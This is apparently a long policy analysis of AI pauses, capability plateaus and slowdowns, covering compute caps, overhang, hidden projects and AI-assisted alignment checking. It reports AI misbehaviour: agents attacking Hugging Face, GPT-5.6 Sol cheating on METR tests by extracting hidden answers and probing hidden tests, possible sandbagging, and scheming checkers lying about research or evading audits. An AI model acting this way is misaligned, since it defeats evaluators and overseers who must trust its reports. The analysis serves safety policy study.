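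An early halt relies less on control but has to last longer. Carlsmith expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain, because many countries and companies could build dangerous AI, a new government might withdraw from the agreement, and limits on algorithmic research are difficult to verify. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a ban that has no serious plan for approving safe systems. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement may not last long enough. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between risking its success and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. A country that abandoned an early halt would at least start from weaker systems, which would leave more time to negotiate again.

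### If an agreement takes years anyway

Dickens concedes in a footnote that AI may already have reached human level by the time governments are ready to pause. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the deal in AI 2040 comes in 2029. On that timetable, people who want to stop as soon as possible and people who want to wait for human level would get their agreement at about the same time.

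They would also need much the same preparation. In its *Summary* of the paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI proposes that if a halt isn't yet politically feasible, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development. They could build it without agreeing that they would ever need it. Carlsmith supports the same idea under the name "building the brakes", and Plan A also depends on tracing and monitoring chips.

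If governments signed MIRI's treaty that late, the result would partly resemble a plateau, because people could keep using the models they already had. But developers would have to stop making AI more capable immediately, whereas under Plan A they would first make it more capable, up to the expert-level ceiling. Inspectors enforcing the treaty would also have to prevent people from using existing models to build better ones.

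The choice between MIRI's treaty and Plan A depends largely on whether control works at expert level. If it does, the treaty would prevent a great deal of useful research. If it doesn't, systems under Plan A would become more powerful for several years without any reliable way to contain them.

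## The case for continuing to scale in small steps

Some people would set no fixed ceiling on AI capabilities, whether at today's level or expert level, and would use each slightly stronger system to help align the next. Many of them now also want to take these steps more slowly. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

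### Evidence that only stronger systems can supply

During a hold, researchers cannot test a method on any model above the ceiling. One participant in an online debate about pausing supposes a method has a 25 percent chance of failing at each new generation of models. If developers checked the method during a hold and then relied on it for four more generations without testing it again, it would have about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of still working on the last. Testing at each generation would let researchers discover a failure soon after it arose and repair the method before the next step, although it would not make the method itself more reliable.

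A new level of capability provides evidence, but people need time to interpret it. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an exchange from August 2026, researchers had sounded optimistic a few months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and many became much more worried afterwards, but they still disagreed about what the attack meant. One person quoted in the exchange thinks the test had put the agents in a situation that brings out such behaviour, and that current models behave well in ordinary work.

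*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security policy proposal, warns that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of fully automated AI research on a large scale without risking disaster. It describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A developer that used to produce a new generation every six months would then produce one every 18 days. The steps might still be small in capability, but hardly any check could be finished between them.

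Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a single solution to control such a process either. They compare it to steering a large institution, which can drift from its purpose and needs continual correction. This counts against relying on a single plateau to settle alignment, but also against scaling faster than people can make corrections.

### Whether research stalls without new systems

Belrose (2023) made an early case against pausing in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers observe a model, choose a correction and see whether it works. A pause at that time would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered already well aligned. Belrose also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable, because training models to follow instructions had also made them more useful.

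Belrose cited the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as a precedent. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. In Belrose's view, a pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

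The precedent is a poor fit for a plateau near human level, where researchers would have systems far stronger than GPT-4 and more AI-generated findings than they could check. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier post on responsible scaling, said there was already a huge amount to learn from the models of its day, and Matuschak notes in *Slow down AI* that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability came from very small systems. The break-ins of 2026 have also made it harder to claim that existing models are too well behaved to be worth studying. One reader objected that the failure of the earlier theories did not show that experiments on current models would succeed, since both could fail.

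The worry about untested theory can also support a plateau. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025) compares alignment with fundamental physics, where the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson that everyone expected but produced too little new data to help theorists make major progress. Its author thinks that alignment researchers would have stalled too without models like GPT-4, however long they had. But the author concludes that developers should stop once AI makes AI researchers about ten times as productive, and stay there for at least a year and preferably two or three, because systems at that level would supply useful data and help with the research. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the 2023 debate, describes a similar "surgical pause", timed so that researchers have advanced models to experiment on. Both arguments favor holding capabilities at a later point, and they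 would count against holding at all only if research stalls at every level before it has made the next one safe.

Stronger models might also be better checkers. Belrose expected well-tested systems of one generation to help align the next, provided that each was only modestly more capable than the last. The trusted checker is then always one generation weaker than the system it checks. Developers could use the new system as a checker only after somebody had checked it. Human understanding may still limit the pace, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect.

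### A slowdown instead of a pause

A slowdown would still produce new evidence and would leave more time to study it. Under one recent proposal, AI would take five to ten years to make as much progress as it did in 2025. Governments could start slowing AI progress as soon as they were able, without having to choose the right moment to stop or resume. In the earlier worked example, a fivefold slowdown would close the safety gap in 15 months, compared with 6 months for a full hold.

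*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that the leading labs agree to slow their deployments step by step, because they would not accept an immediate stop. This would give the rest of the world more time to adapt but, like shelving a public release, would not slow development inside the labs.

A supporter of pausing replied to the five-to-ten-year proposal that if researchers turned out to need more capable systems, governments could lift the pause and let capabilities rise slowly. They also argued that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right moment to stop, and that a pause is simpler to enforce than a slowdown, which would require inspectors to measure how fast capabilities are rising. They admitted, however, that few people had worked out what a slowdown would look like, so it might prove easier than it seems.

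The supporter also replied that scaling has the same problem as a pause, because nobody knows when it is safe to go on, and that the only evidence scaling adds is that everyone is still alive. That understates the evidence, since people can survive a model's failures and learn from them, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. But surviving one step does not show that the next is safe, and a developer that plans to keep scaling needs to establish this more often than one that has stopped.

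Opponents of a pause disagree about whether it would last too long or end too soon. Belrose expected the decision to lift it to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. A commenter on Raemon's *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff* (2025) fears instead that a global shutdown might end after an election, the death of a leader or a loss of confidence in inspections, and that the world would then rush through the remaining stages at about the same risk as before. In the "controlled takeoff" of the title, governments would gather AI chips where inspectors can watch them and let research continue slowly. The commenter argues that this would slow every stage if it succeeded.

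This argument compares a shutdown that fails with a slowdown that succeeds. An election could also end a slowdown, and by then the world would have stronger systems and be closer to the dangerous ones. But researchers would have learned something from those stronger systems. Raemon prefers a shutdown but considers a controlled takeoff much better than the present course, partly because it would make a shutdown easier to achieve. The commenter would accept a short shutdown to prepare for a controlled takeoff.

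### Whether states would hold back

Some proposed moratoriums would take effect when tests detected dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or autonomous operation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this implausible because those are the capabilities militaries want. A government would see a positive test as a sign that it was about to get something valuable. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Before the first atomic bomb test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

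The objection gives little support to unrestricted scaling. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject leaving developers alone, and they expect people to lose control if fully automated AI research runs at full speed. They would rely on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. Carlsmith considers this dangerously unstable, since it works only as long as countries cannot defend their projects against sabotage, but he counts it as an advantage that it needs less deliberate coordination than a treaty.

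Secrecy also makes a plateau harder to hold. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, points out that weapons of mass destruction are of little use unless rivals know about them, whereas AI benefits its owner even in secret. Antra expects limits on training to last three or four years at most before somebody breaks them. The pause supporter in the exchange became more wary, but still thought a treaty could work if governments planned the rules and incentives well in advance. Part of the disagreement is about values, since antra would accept some futures in which humans lose power and so has less reason to make sacrifices for more time under human control.

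Governments have given up profitable technologies before. Participants in the 2023 debate mentioned the ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Industry had to replace them with costlier substitutes, though CFCs offered no military advantage. Carlsmith puts more weight on the chance that political will changes as the dangers become obvious, and cites the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as a sign of what countries can do when they feel threatened.

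A state that refuses to stop at a plateau for fear of its rivals would have much the same reason not to slow down. The objection is weaker against a slowdown, though, because a state gives up less by slowing down than by stopping.

### Restraint at every level

Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make most of the progress they need, after which the race resumes as before. He would instead apply safety standards again at each capability level, more like a responsible scaling policy extended beyond one company. Developers would have a realistic way to meet the standards, and nobody would assume that alignment had been solved for good.

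The standards could also loosen if unapproved projects were catching up. Waiting would then be more dangerous, and Carlsmith thinks it might make sense to approve a step on weaker evidence. As with Anthropic's changed pledge, this flexibility could become an excuse to continue, so someone independent would have to judge how close those projects were.

Another supporter of stepwise restraint describes progress as a staircase. Capabilities would stay flat until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful existing systems, and then rise to the next step. The commenter was responding to a comparison of aligning future AI today to making jetliners safe while people still fly turboprops. In the commenter's version, the turboprops still crash sometimes and nobody fully understands why, so engineers should understand them before anyone builds a jet.

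Regulators could limit some kinds of AI capability while letting others advance. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to develop AI tools that lack at least one of the three. Narrow medical systems, for example, could then improve while AI systems that do research autonomously stayed at a fixed level. Carlsmith expects such plans to lose more of AI's benefits than their supporters hope.

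*Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* rejects pausing at each step because every stop adds to the overhang, which the author takes to include robots that a misaligned AI could later take over. Society may also become less stable during the wait, for instance if AI surveillance lets a dictatorship make opposition impossible. The author would rather spend the available time at the capability level where AI helps alignment research most. This is a good argument against long stops while AI is weak, but it does not show that one stop near human level would be enough.

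### What each schedule lets researchers check

Suppose governments will accept five years of delay in total. They could hold capabilities at a plateau once for five years, hold them five times for a year each, or let them grow continuously but more slowly.

| Schedule | Time for checks at one level | Evidence from stronger systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-year hold | Up to five years | None until the hold ends | No time left to check again at later levels |
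| Five one-year holds | Up to one year | After each hold | Slow checks may not finish, and each step needs approval |
| Continuous slow growth | No fixed period | Throughout | The next model does not wait for results |

A five-year hold suits slow checks, such as monitoring a method in real work for several years or settling a theoretical dispute. With repeated holds, researchers can also predict before each step which methods will keep working, then see whether they were right. A record of these predictions would show how far to trust their claims about the next capability level.

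If capabilities keep growing, the system that researchers are studying soon stops being the strongest. This matters less if growth is slow enough. If 2025's progress were spread over five to ten years, capabilities would advance during a one-year study by only as much as they did in about five to ten weeks of 2025. But developers could still build the next model after a bad result unless somebody had the power to turn the slowdown into a hold. Governments could also combine the schedules, with a long hold near human level and shorter ones afterwards.

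### Observations that would favour one schedule

Researchers can already measure how well alignment findings carry over by taking methods that worked on one generation of models and testing them on later ones. If most methods kept working, or if researchers could predict which would fail, a long hold could do much to prepare for higher capability levels. Frequent unpredicted failures would favour shorter holds, with new checks after each.

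Scaling in small steps looks better if a new system's faults first appear in minor incidents that monitors catch quickly. It looks worse if monitors miss deception that testers have planted, or if companies learn of serious misbehaviour only long after it happened, because developers would then take the risk of each step without reliably getting the evidence meant to justify it. It also looks worse if capabilities jump suddenly, because developers could not then keep the steps small.

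Researchers could test whether scaling helps with checking by planting errors in reports written by successive generations of models and having each generation review its own reports. If the share of errors caught rose, that would support the claim that stronger models are better checkers. If it stayed level, the reports would be getting harder to check as fast as the checkers improved, and scaling wouldn't improve checking overall.

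During a hold, researchers could also use the number of confirmed findings to judge whether they needed stronger systems. They would have little need for them while the number kept growing steadily. If it levelled off, they would have to find out why. If the cause was a shortage of checkers, they would need more checkers or a longer hold. The case for another step up in capability would be stronger if the checkers had time to spare and the remaining questions concerned behaviour that no permitted model showed.

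## Whether capabilities would stay level

A hold works only if AI systems stop becoming more capable while it lasts. Governments would have to define the level and measure whether a model has reached it. They would then have to keep capabilities at that level while engineers continued to improve chips, methods and the ways people use existing models.

### Finding the line

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) considers "human-level AI" poorly defined because the term doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities, and current systems already exceed people at some tasks. AI systems improve unevenly, so they pass human level at different times on different tasks. For example, Anthropic's models far outperform skilled researchers at speeding up training code but rarely improve on a good research decision.

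Governments could base a ceiling on an AI system's weakest skill or on its strongest. Top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best people in every field, so a system reaches that level only when its weakest skill does. By then it might be far better than any human at programming or hacking. A ceiling that applied as soon as any one skill passed human level would have stopped development years ago, before AI could do useful alignment research. Separate limits for dangerous skills would avoid both problems in principle. In practice, training that makes a model better at programming also tends to make it better at hacking and AI research, so developers could not easily improve one skill without the others.

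Whatever the definition, somebody has to test models against it, and the best-known test is at its limit. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon is longer than any of them, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

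This happened in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

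| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If governments had set a ceiling of 50 hours, Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule but above it under either of the other two.

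Testers usually count a task as failed if the model cheated on it. That rule suits a race, in which developers want high scores and should not get credit for cheating. Under a capability ceiling, developers would want low scores, and the rule would help them because a model that cheated on a task it could have done honestly would count as unable to do it. A model might also do badly on purpose. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and testers cannot easily tell a model that holds back from one that lacks the ability.

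METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. An inspector enforcing a ceiling could not be very confident in either, because the company under inspection would supply the scores and a hold is supposed to break the trend. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

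Governments could allow for such errors by setting the ceiling well below the level they fear. Even METR's narrowest interval spans a factor of eight, so the margin would have to be large, which would leave researchers with weaker AI assistants during the hold.

### Growth without a larger model

If governments banned training any model with more compute than the largest existing model used, developers could still get more capability from the models they already have.

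Capabilities could rise without a new model if companies spend more compute at run time. The trade publication R&D World reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark when working as a single model and 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that divides the work among subagents. The earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0. Dividing the work therefore added 3.1 points, about four times the 0.8 points gained from the new model. One benchmark with scores near the top of its scale is weak evidence about AI in general, but it shows that changing how a model is run can matter as much as releasing a new one.

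Better tools have a similar effect. A model that cannot run code has to guess whether its program works. If a developer gives it a computer, a search engine and somewhere to keep notes, the same model can test the program, look up what it does not know and resume work the next day.

Further training can also improve an existing model with much less compute than its original training took. One reader of *AI 2040* worries that newly published techniques could make open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, dangerously capable. A rule that counted only the original training run would miss such improvements, so MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit for retraining.

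Owners can also run more copies, or run each one faster. The number of top-expert-dominating systems in *AI 2040* doubles once or twice a year, so its five-year pause would end with 32 to 1,024 times as many as it began with, all producing work for people to check. A hundred copies can try a hundred ideas in a day, but one copy working 100 times as fast can also take a single idea through a hundred days' worth of successive steps in that time.

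| Source of growth | Would a cap on training compute stop it? |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Yes |
| Further training of existing models | Only if the cap covers all the training a model receives |
| Better training methods | No, since the same compute yields a stronger model |
| More run-time compute, or teams of copies | No |
| Better tools | No |
| More or faster copies | No |

Aguirre would therefore put hard caps on the compute used to run AI as well as to train it, partly to stop systems from working too fast. Chips could enforce the caps through security features like those in modern phones. The caps would also reduce how much alignment research AI systems could do. A government could instead limit the compute used on a single task without limiting the number of copies. But copies can form a team simply by exchanging messages, so inspectors would have to see how the owner organised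 them.

Inspectors would also need to retest old models every few months with the best tools available and plenty of run-time compute. If an old model exceeded the ceiling, a data centre's operator could withdraw it or restrict its tools, but nobody could do the same for a model that people had already downloaded.

### How quickly better methods close the gap

Algorithmic progress undermines a compute cap in two ways. Developers at the cap can train stronger models within it, and projects with far fewer chips can reach the level that the cap was meant to hold. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every h months, and a project has a fraction f of the compute that the leading developer used. The project can match the leader's model after

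t = h × log₂(1/f) months.

Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware* reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI later estimated, with great uncertainty, that it falls sixfold each year, or by half every 4.6 months.

| Project's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months | Sixfold a year |
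|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 47 months | 27 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| One hundredth | 93 months | 53 months | 33 months | 31 months |

So a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in between two and a half and nearly eight years, depending on which estimate of the halving time is right. These figures assume that the project never gets more chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year. If the project's compute grew at that rate, the project would catch up in about 30 months instead of 53 at the 8-month halving time.

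Many more developers would also become able to reach the held level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 2030 would achieve what 10²⁶ did in 2026, and far more developers could afford that.

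These rates of progress come from years when people did most of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models what might happen once AI systems do it. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better at finding the next one, but improvements also get harder to find. In the model, the first effect is stronger, so progress accelerates. The first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed number of chips.

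Forethought examines two limits on the speed of AI progress. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. Both would slow progress, but they might not prevent an intelligence explosion, because better methods reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. A plateau close to full automation is therefore more fragile than one well below it. The systems that do the alignment research could also improve AI, so keeping capabilities level depends on controlling the work people give them.

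### Why a hidden project might need more than a decade

The AI Futures Project is much less worried about small projects. It expects that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its AI chips would need more than 10 years to become dangerous. With f at 0.015, the formula gives only 4 years at the 8-month halving time, and less than 2.5 years at Epoch AI's faster rate.

The formula and the ten-year figure differ partly because they have different targets. The formula shows when a project could match an existing model. The ten years, as Astral Codex Ten explains, run until the hidden project could start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Nobody has AI that good when research resumes under Plan A in 2030. One commenter on *AI 2040* took the scenario to mean that a hidden Chinese project would reach top-expert-dominating AI in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. In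 the version where everyone races, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The commenter asked why the hidden project should need more than ten years to do one year of work.

One of the authors replied that the project would have very little computing power. The scenario gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project would have about 1/200 of the computing power behind that one year of work. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power, the work would take 200 years. If it rose only with the square root, the work would take about 14 years, which is close to the dates the commenter read off. The team's own model is more detailed than either rule, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on how research speed scales with computing power.

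The authors also expect methods to improve more slowly in a hidden project. The 8-month halving time describes a large field whose researchers had more chips every year. In the same discussion, one author imagined a hidden project with 100,000 chips in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, and supposed that its methods would improve by a factor of 10 to 100 over a decade. At the 8-month halving time, they would improve by a factor of about 33,000. At the slower pace, the project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need 9 to 18 years to match the models that existed when it started.

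That slower pace applies only if the project has to find the methods itself. Under Plan A it could copy whatever licensed companies published, although regulators would try to hold new methods back. An earlier critic doubted that regulators could cut algorithmic progress to less than half its normal speed. At half speed, the hidden project would match the starting level in about 8 years. It would have to advance well beyond that level to become dangerous, so ten years is still possible. But the margin is much smaller than the authors' figure implies.

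Readers disagree about how much algorithmic progress small projects could use. One estimates that about 90 percent of it helps mainly in large training runs. If so, the formula overstates how fast small projects would progress. Another expects researchers to find a learning method efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. The human brain is some evidence for the second view. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that running a brain takes about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second and calculates that 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would supply at least 1.5 million times that. So hardware might not limit a hidden project if its methods were as efficient as the brain, though nobody knows how to find such methods.

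The size of the project is uncertain too. The same commenter quotes the team's supplement on covert projects, which estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal without giving the United States clear evidence. Another reader points out that most chips may fail after about five years of use. A project that could not replace them would shrink long before its decade was over.

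### Overhang

A hold can keep AI systems at one level while the means of building stronger ones accumulate. This overhang consists of chips that people bought to run existing models but could use for training, and methods that researchers have found but are not allowed to apply at full scale. If the hold ends suddenly, developers can use both at once.

Suppose the next dangerous level takes 100 times as much effective compute as the held level. Suppose also that the number of chips grows 2.25-fold a year, as in the AI 2027 forecast, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every 8 months. Effective compute then grows about 6.4-fold a year, and developers who never stopped would reach the next level in 30 months. If they hold for two years first, the time they need afterwards depends on whether the number of chips kept growing and methods kept improving during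 the hold.

| What grew during a two-year hold | Time to the next level after the hold | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 6 months | 30 months |
| Methods only | 16 months | 40 months |
| Chips only | 19 months | 43 months |
| Neither | 30 months | 54 months |

If developers keep adding chips and improving methods during the hold, it does not delay the next level. Researchers get two years to study systems at the held level, but developers then make in 6 months an advance that would have taken 30, which leaves much less time to notice and correct problems. The real effect would probably be smaller, because methods would improve more slowly without large training runs to test them, and developers would still have to wait for each new model to finish training. But developers would also end the hold with many more AI researchers than they had at the start, which could make the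 later advance even faster.

Carlsmith lists overhang as one way restraint can do harm, since it may release progress into a society that has not adapted to it. That is mainly an argument against ending a hold all at once. If governments relaxed the limits gradually, developers could use only a little of the overhang at a time. The danger is greatest when an agreement collapses, which is why Plan A provides for destroying the chips built since the deal.

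### Tighter limits, secrecy and fewer experiments

To keep capabilities level, governments would have to lower a compute limit as fast as methods improved. If the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty halved every 8 months, it would reach 10²² after 53 months. 16 H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters, of which there are far more.

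Whoever sets the compute limit would also have to guess how fast to lower it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 5 months, the limit would have to fall to about a twenty-eighth of its original value over two years, but only to about a third if the compute needed halves every 14 months. Lowering the limit too slowly would let capabilities rise, while lowering it too fast would ban harmless work, including alignment experiments. Even at the right pace, the limit would not stop existing models from becoming more capable through better tools or longer run times.

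Restricting the supply of chips would also reduce the overhang. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that holds capabilities back mainly by limiting computing power rather than algorithms, which it describes as easier to enforce. One person who worked on the scenario thinks that in many cases heavy restrictions on chip supply could by themselves add 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving at a slower pace.

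Restricting publication would help most against small projects. The example project with 1.5 percent of the compute would catch up in 4 years if it had full access to methods that kept improving at the usual pace. Complete secrecy might extend this to between 9 and 18 years. That is the longest delay secrecy could produce, because an employee who left to join the project or an independent discovery would shorten it. Secrecy also would not stop a leading developer from using its own discoveries, or remove access to methods that researchers have already published.

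Limits on experiments would slow the research that produces capability gains, including at the leading companies. They would work well if most improvements needed large test runs, but badly if researchers could find them with a few chips, because inspectors would be unlikely to notice such small experiments. They would also hinder alignment research, which needs many of the same experiments. For instance, a method that makes a model's training more predictable may also make it cheaper. One *AI 2040* author thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without some algorithmic progress as a side effect. Inspectors could make developers register their experiments and shelve any method that cut the cost of training, but the people who ran the experiments would still know how the method worked.

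## Whether AI researchers at that level could finish the checking

A plateau would achieve little unless researchers finished enough of the checking before it ended. There are too few human alignment researchers to do this alone, so most plans for a plateau give AI systems much of the checking as well as the research.

### Checkers that also need checking

At the start of a hold, nobody would know whether the AI systems doing the research were aligned. A system with hidden aims could falsely report that a promising method for exposing such aims had failed. People could ask another AI system to review the report, but they would have no more reason to trust that system than the first.

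The same difficulty arises at every later step up in capability. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which Agent 0 helps to produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. If each assessment were 95 percent likely to be right, independently of the others, all ten in a chain of ten would be right only about 60 percent of the time. Besides assessing whether the next agent is scheming, people have to estimate at each step whether they will be able to judge its alignment research.

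The chain can break because Agent 0 sabotages the research, because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, or because a convincing solution contains errors that everyone misses. A hold works well when nobody finds a solution, since everyone knows this and can keep waiting. Sabotage and unnoticed errors both look like success, so either might lead people to end the hold.

Some of these errors would be unlike the ones human reviewers are used to. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names its test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few reviewers would look for this mistake because few human researchers would make it. Agents may also come to invent the measures of alignment that other agents try to optimize. A flaw in such a measure would affect every study that used it.

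*alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the whole approach. It argues that AI companies face a problem so hard that they do not expect to solve it themselves, and that they plan to hand it to slightly superhuman AI, a technique nobody has ever used. This is a good reason not to count on success. The objection applies more strongly to companies that keep scaling, because if the technique fails during a hold, a stronger model is not already on the way.

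### Building trust in stages

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains how the AI Futures Project would extend trust gradually. People first contain the systems and have independently trained AI systems watch one another. They then get what useful work they can from systems they do not yet trust. They use better training data, redesigned training and tools for reading a model's internal activity to try to produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation. Vast numbers of these systems then work on designs whose safety people can understand or even prove.

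Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the starting difficulty a "bootstraps problem" and suggests it may be milder than it sounds, because people already get useful work out of slightly misaligned systems. Expert-level systems may be more misaligned, but perhaps not so much that they constantly oppose their developers.

The hardest stage is going from a useful system to an honest one. Containment can stop a system from doing damage outside, but it does not ensure that the system's research is correct. Early on, people would therefore want work they can check without trusting whoever did it, such as a proof that a simple program can verify or a bug that anyone can reproduce. At some point they would also have to decide that a system has become honest.

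Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to make that decision without first solving alignment, which it says could easily take many years. Developers would audit each model with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as reading its internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. No single audit would have to be reliable, because a misaligned model would have to get past all of them.

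Repeated attempts make the audits less trustworthy, because a developer who retrains until something passes may end up with a model that merely evades them. Let a be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and e the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the share of passing models that are misaligned is

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

Suppose a misaligned model has a 1 percent chance of passing the audits. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a developer needs about two attempts to get a pass, and only 1 percent of passing models are misaligned. If one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the developer needs about 50 attempts, and half of the passing models are misaligned. So a long run of failures is a reason to doubt the model that finally passes. Developers learn from each failure, which makes later attempts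 more likely to produce an aligned model, but they also change the training in response to the audits, which can make a misaligned model more likely to pass. Anthropic thinks a full set of excellent audits might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, while a set of two or three might fail after a handful.

Anthropic designed this approach for systems around the level of human experts. It expects the approach to weaken once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they could then evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of. That supports a fairly low capability ceiling, since top-expert-dominating AI may already be close to the point where the audits stop being convincing.

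### Testing the checkers on known answers

People can also test an AI checker on questions they already have the answers to. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* suggests keeping everything written after 2020 out of a system's training data, then seeing whether it can forecast events and discover the key results of major research fields for itself. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for anyone else. Non-specialists would answer them with AI help, and the specialist would mark the answers. They also propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team try to find the errors with AI help.

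These tests measure ability much better than motive. A scheming system could correctly answer the questions whose answers are already known and lie only about the others. Adding checkers helps only if they differ, since copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes.

### Level ability and growing output

Capping the ability of AI systems does not limit how much research they produce. In *AI 2040*, the number of expert-level systems doubles once or twice a year during the pause. Kokotajlo talks about systems that think 100 times as fast as people, but human checkers would read no faster than they do now.

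Suppose AI systems produce 100 findings a month when the hold begins, and people can check 100 a month. If the number of systems doubles at the end of each year and output doubles with it, the systems produce 37,200 findings in five years, and people check 6,000 of them. Checking the remaining 31,200 would take another 26 years. If the number of systems doubled twice a year instead, about 608,000 findings would be unchecked after five years, and checking them would take about five centuries.

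AI help reduces the backlog only by reducing the human work each check needs. The table shows the backlog after five years if the number of systems doubles every year and AI systems do their part of each check instantly.

| Share of each check done by AI | Findings still waiting | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,200 | 26 years |
| Half | 26,400 | 11 years |
| 90 percent | 7,200 | About 7 months |

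To keep up indefinitely, people would have to halve their time per finding every year. By the sixth year they would spend 1/32 of the original time on each, and AI systems would do nearly all the checking of one another's work. The backlog would be gone, but the checking would be reliable only if those systems were trustworthy.

A backlog need not prolong a hold. In the earlier example of the safety gap, the developer needed only six more confirmed findings, and the rest could wait. But somebody has to choose which findings to check, and if an AI system chooses, people depend on its judgement about what matters. New findings also build on old ones. If a result rests on ten unchecked findings, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 35 percent.

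Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to read. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the studies had captured. This would save people a great deal of reading, but a faithful condensation would repeat the original papers' mistakes. The people running the hold could also limit how many AI copies do new research and assign the others to replication.

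### What extra labour can speed up

Large numbers of AI systems would shorten some checks far more than others.

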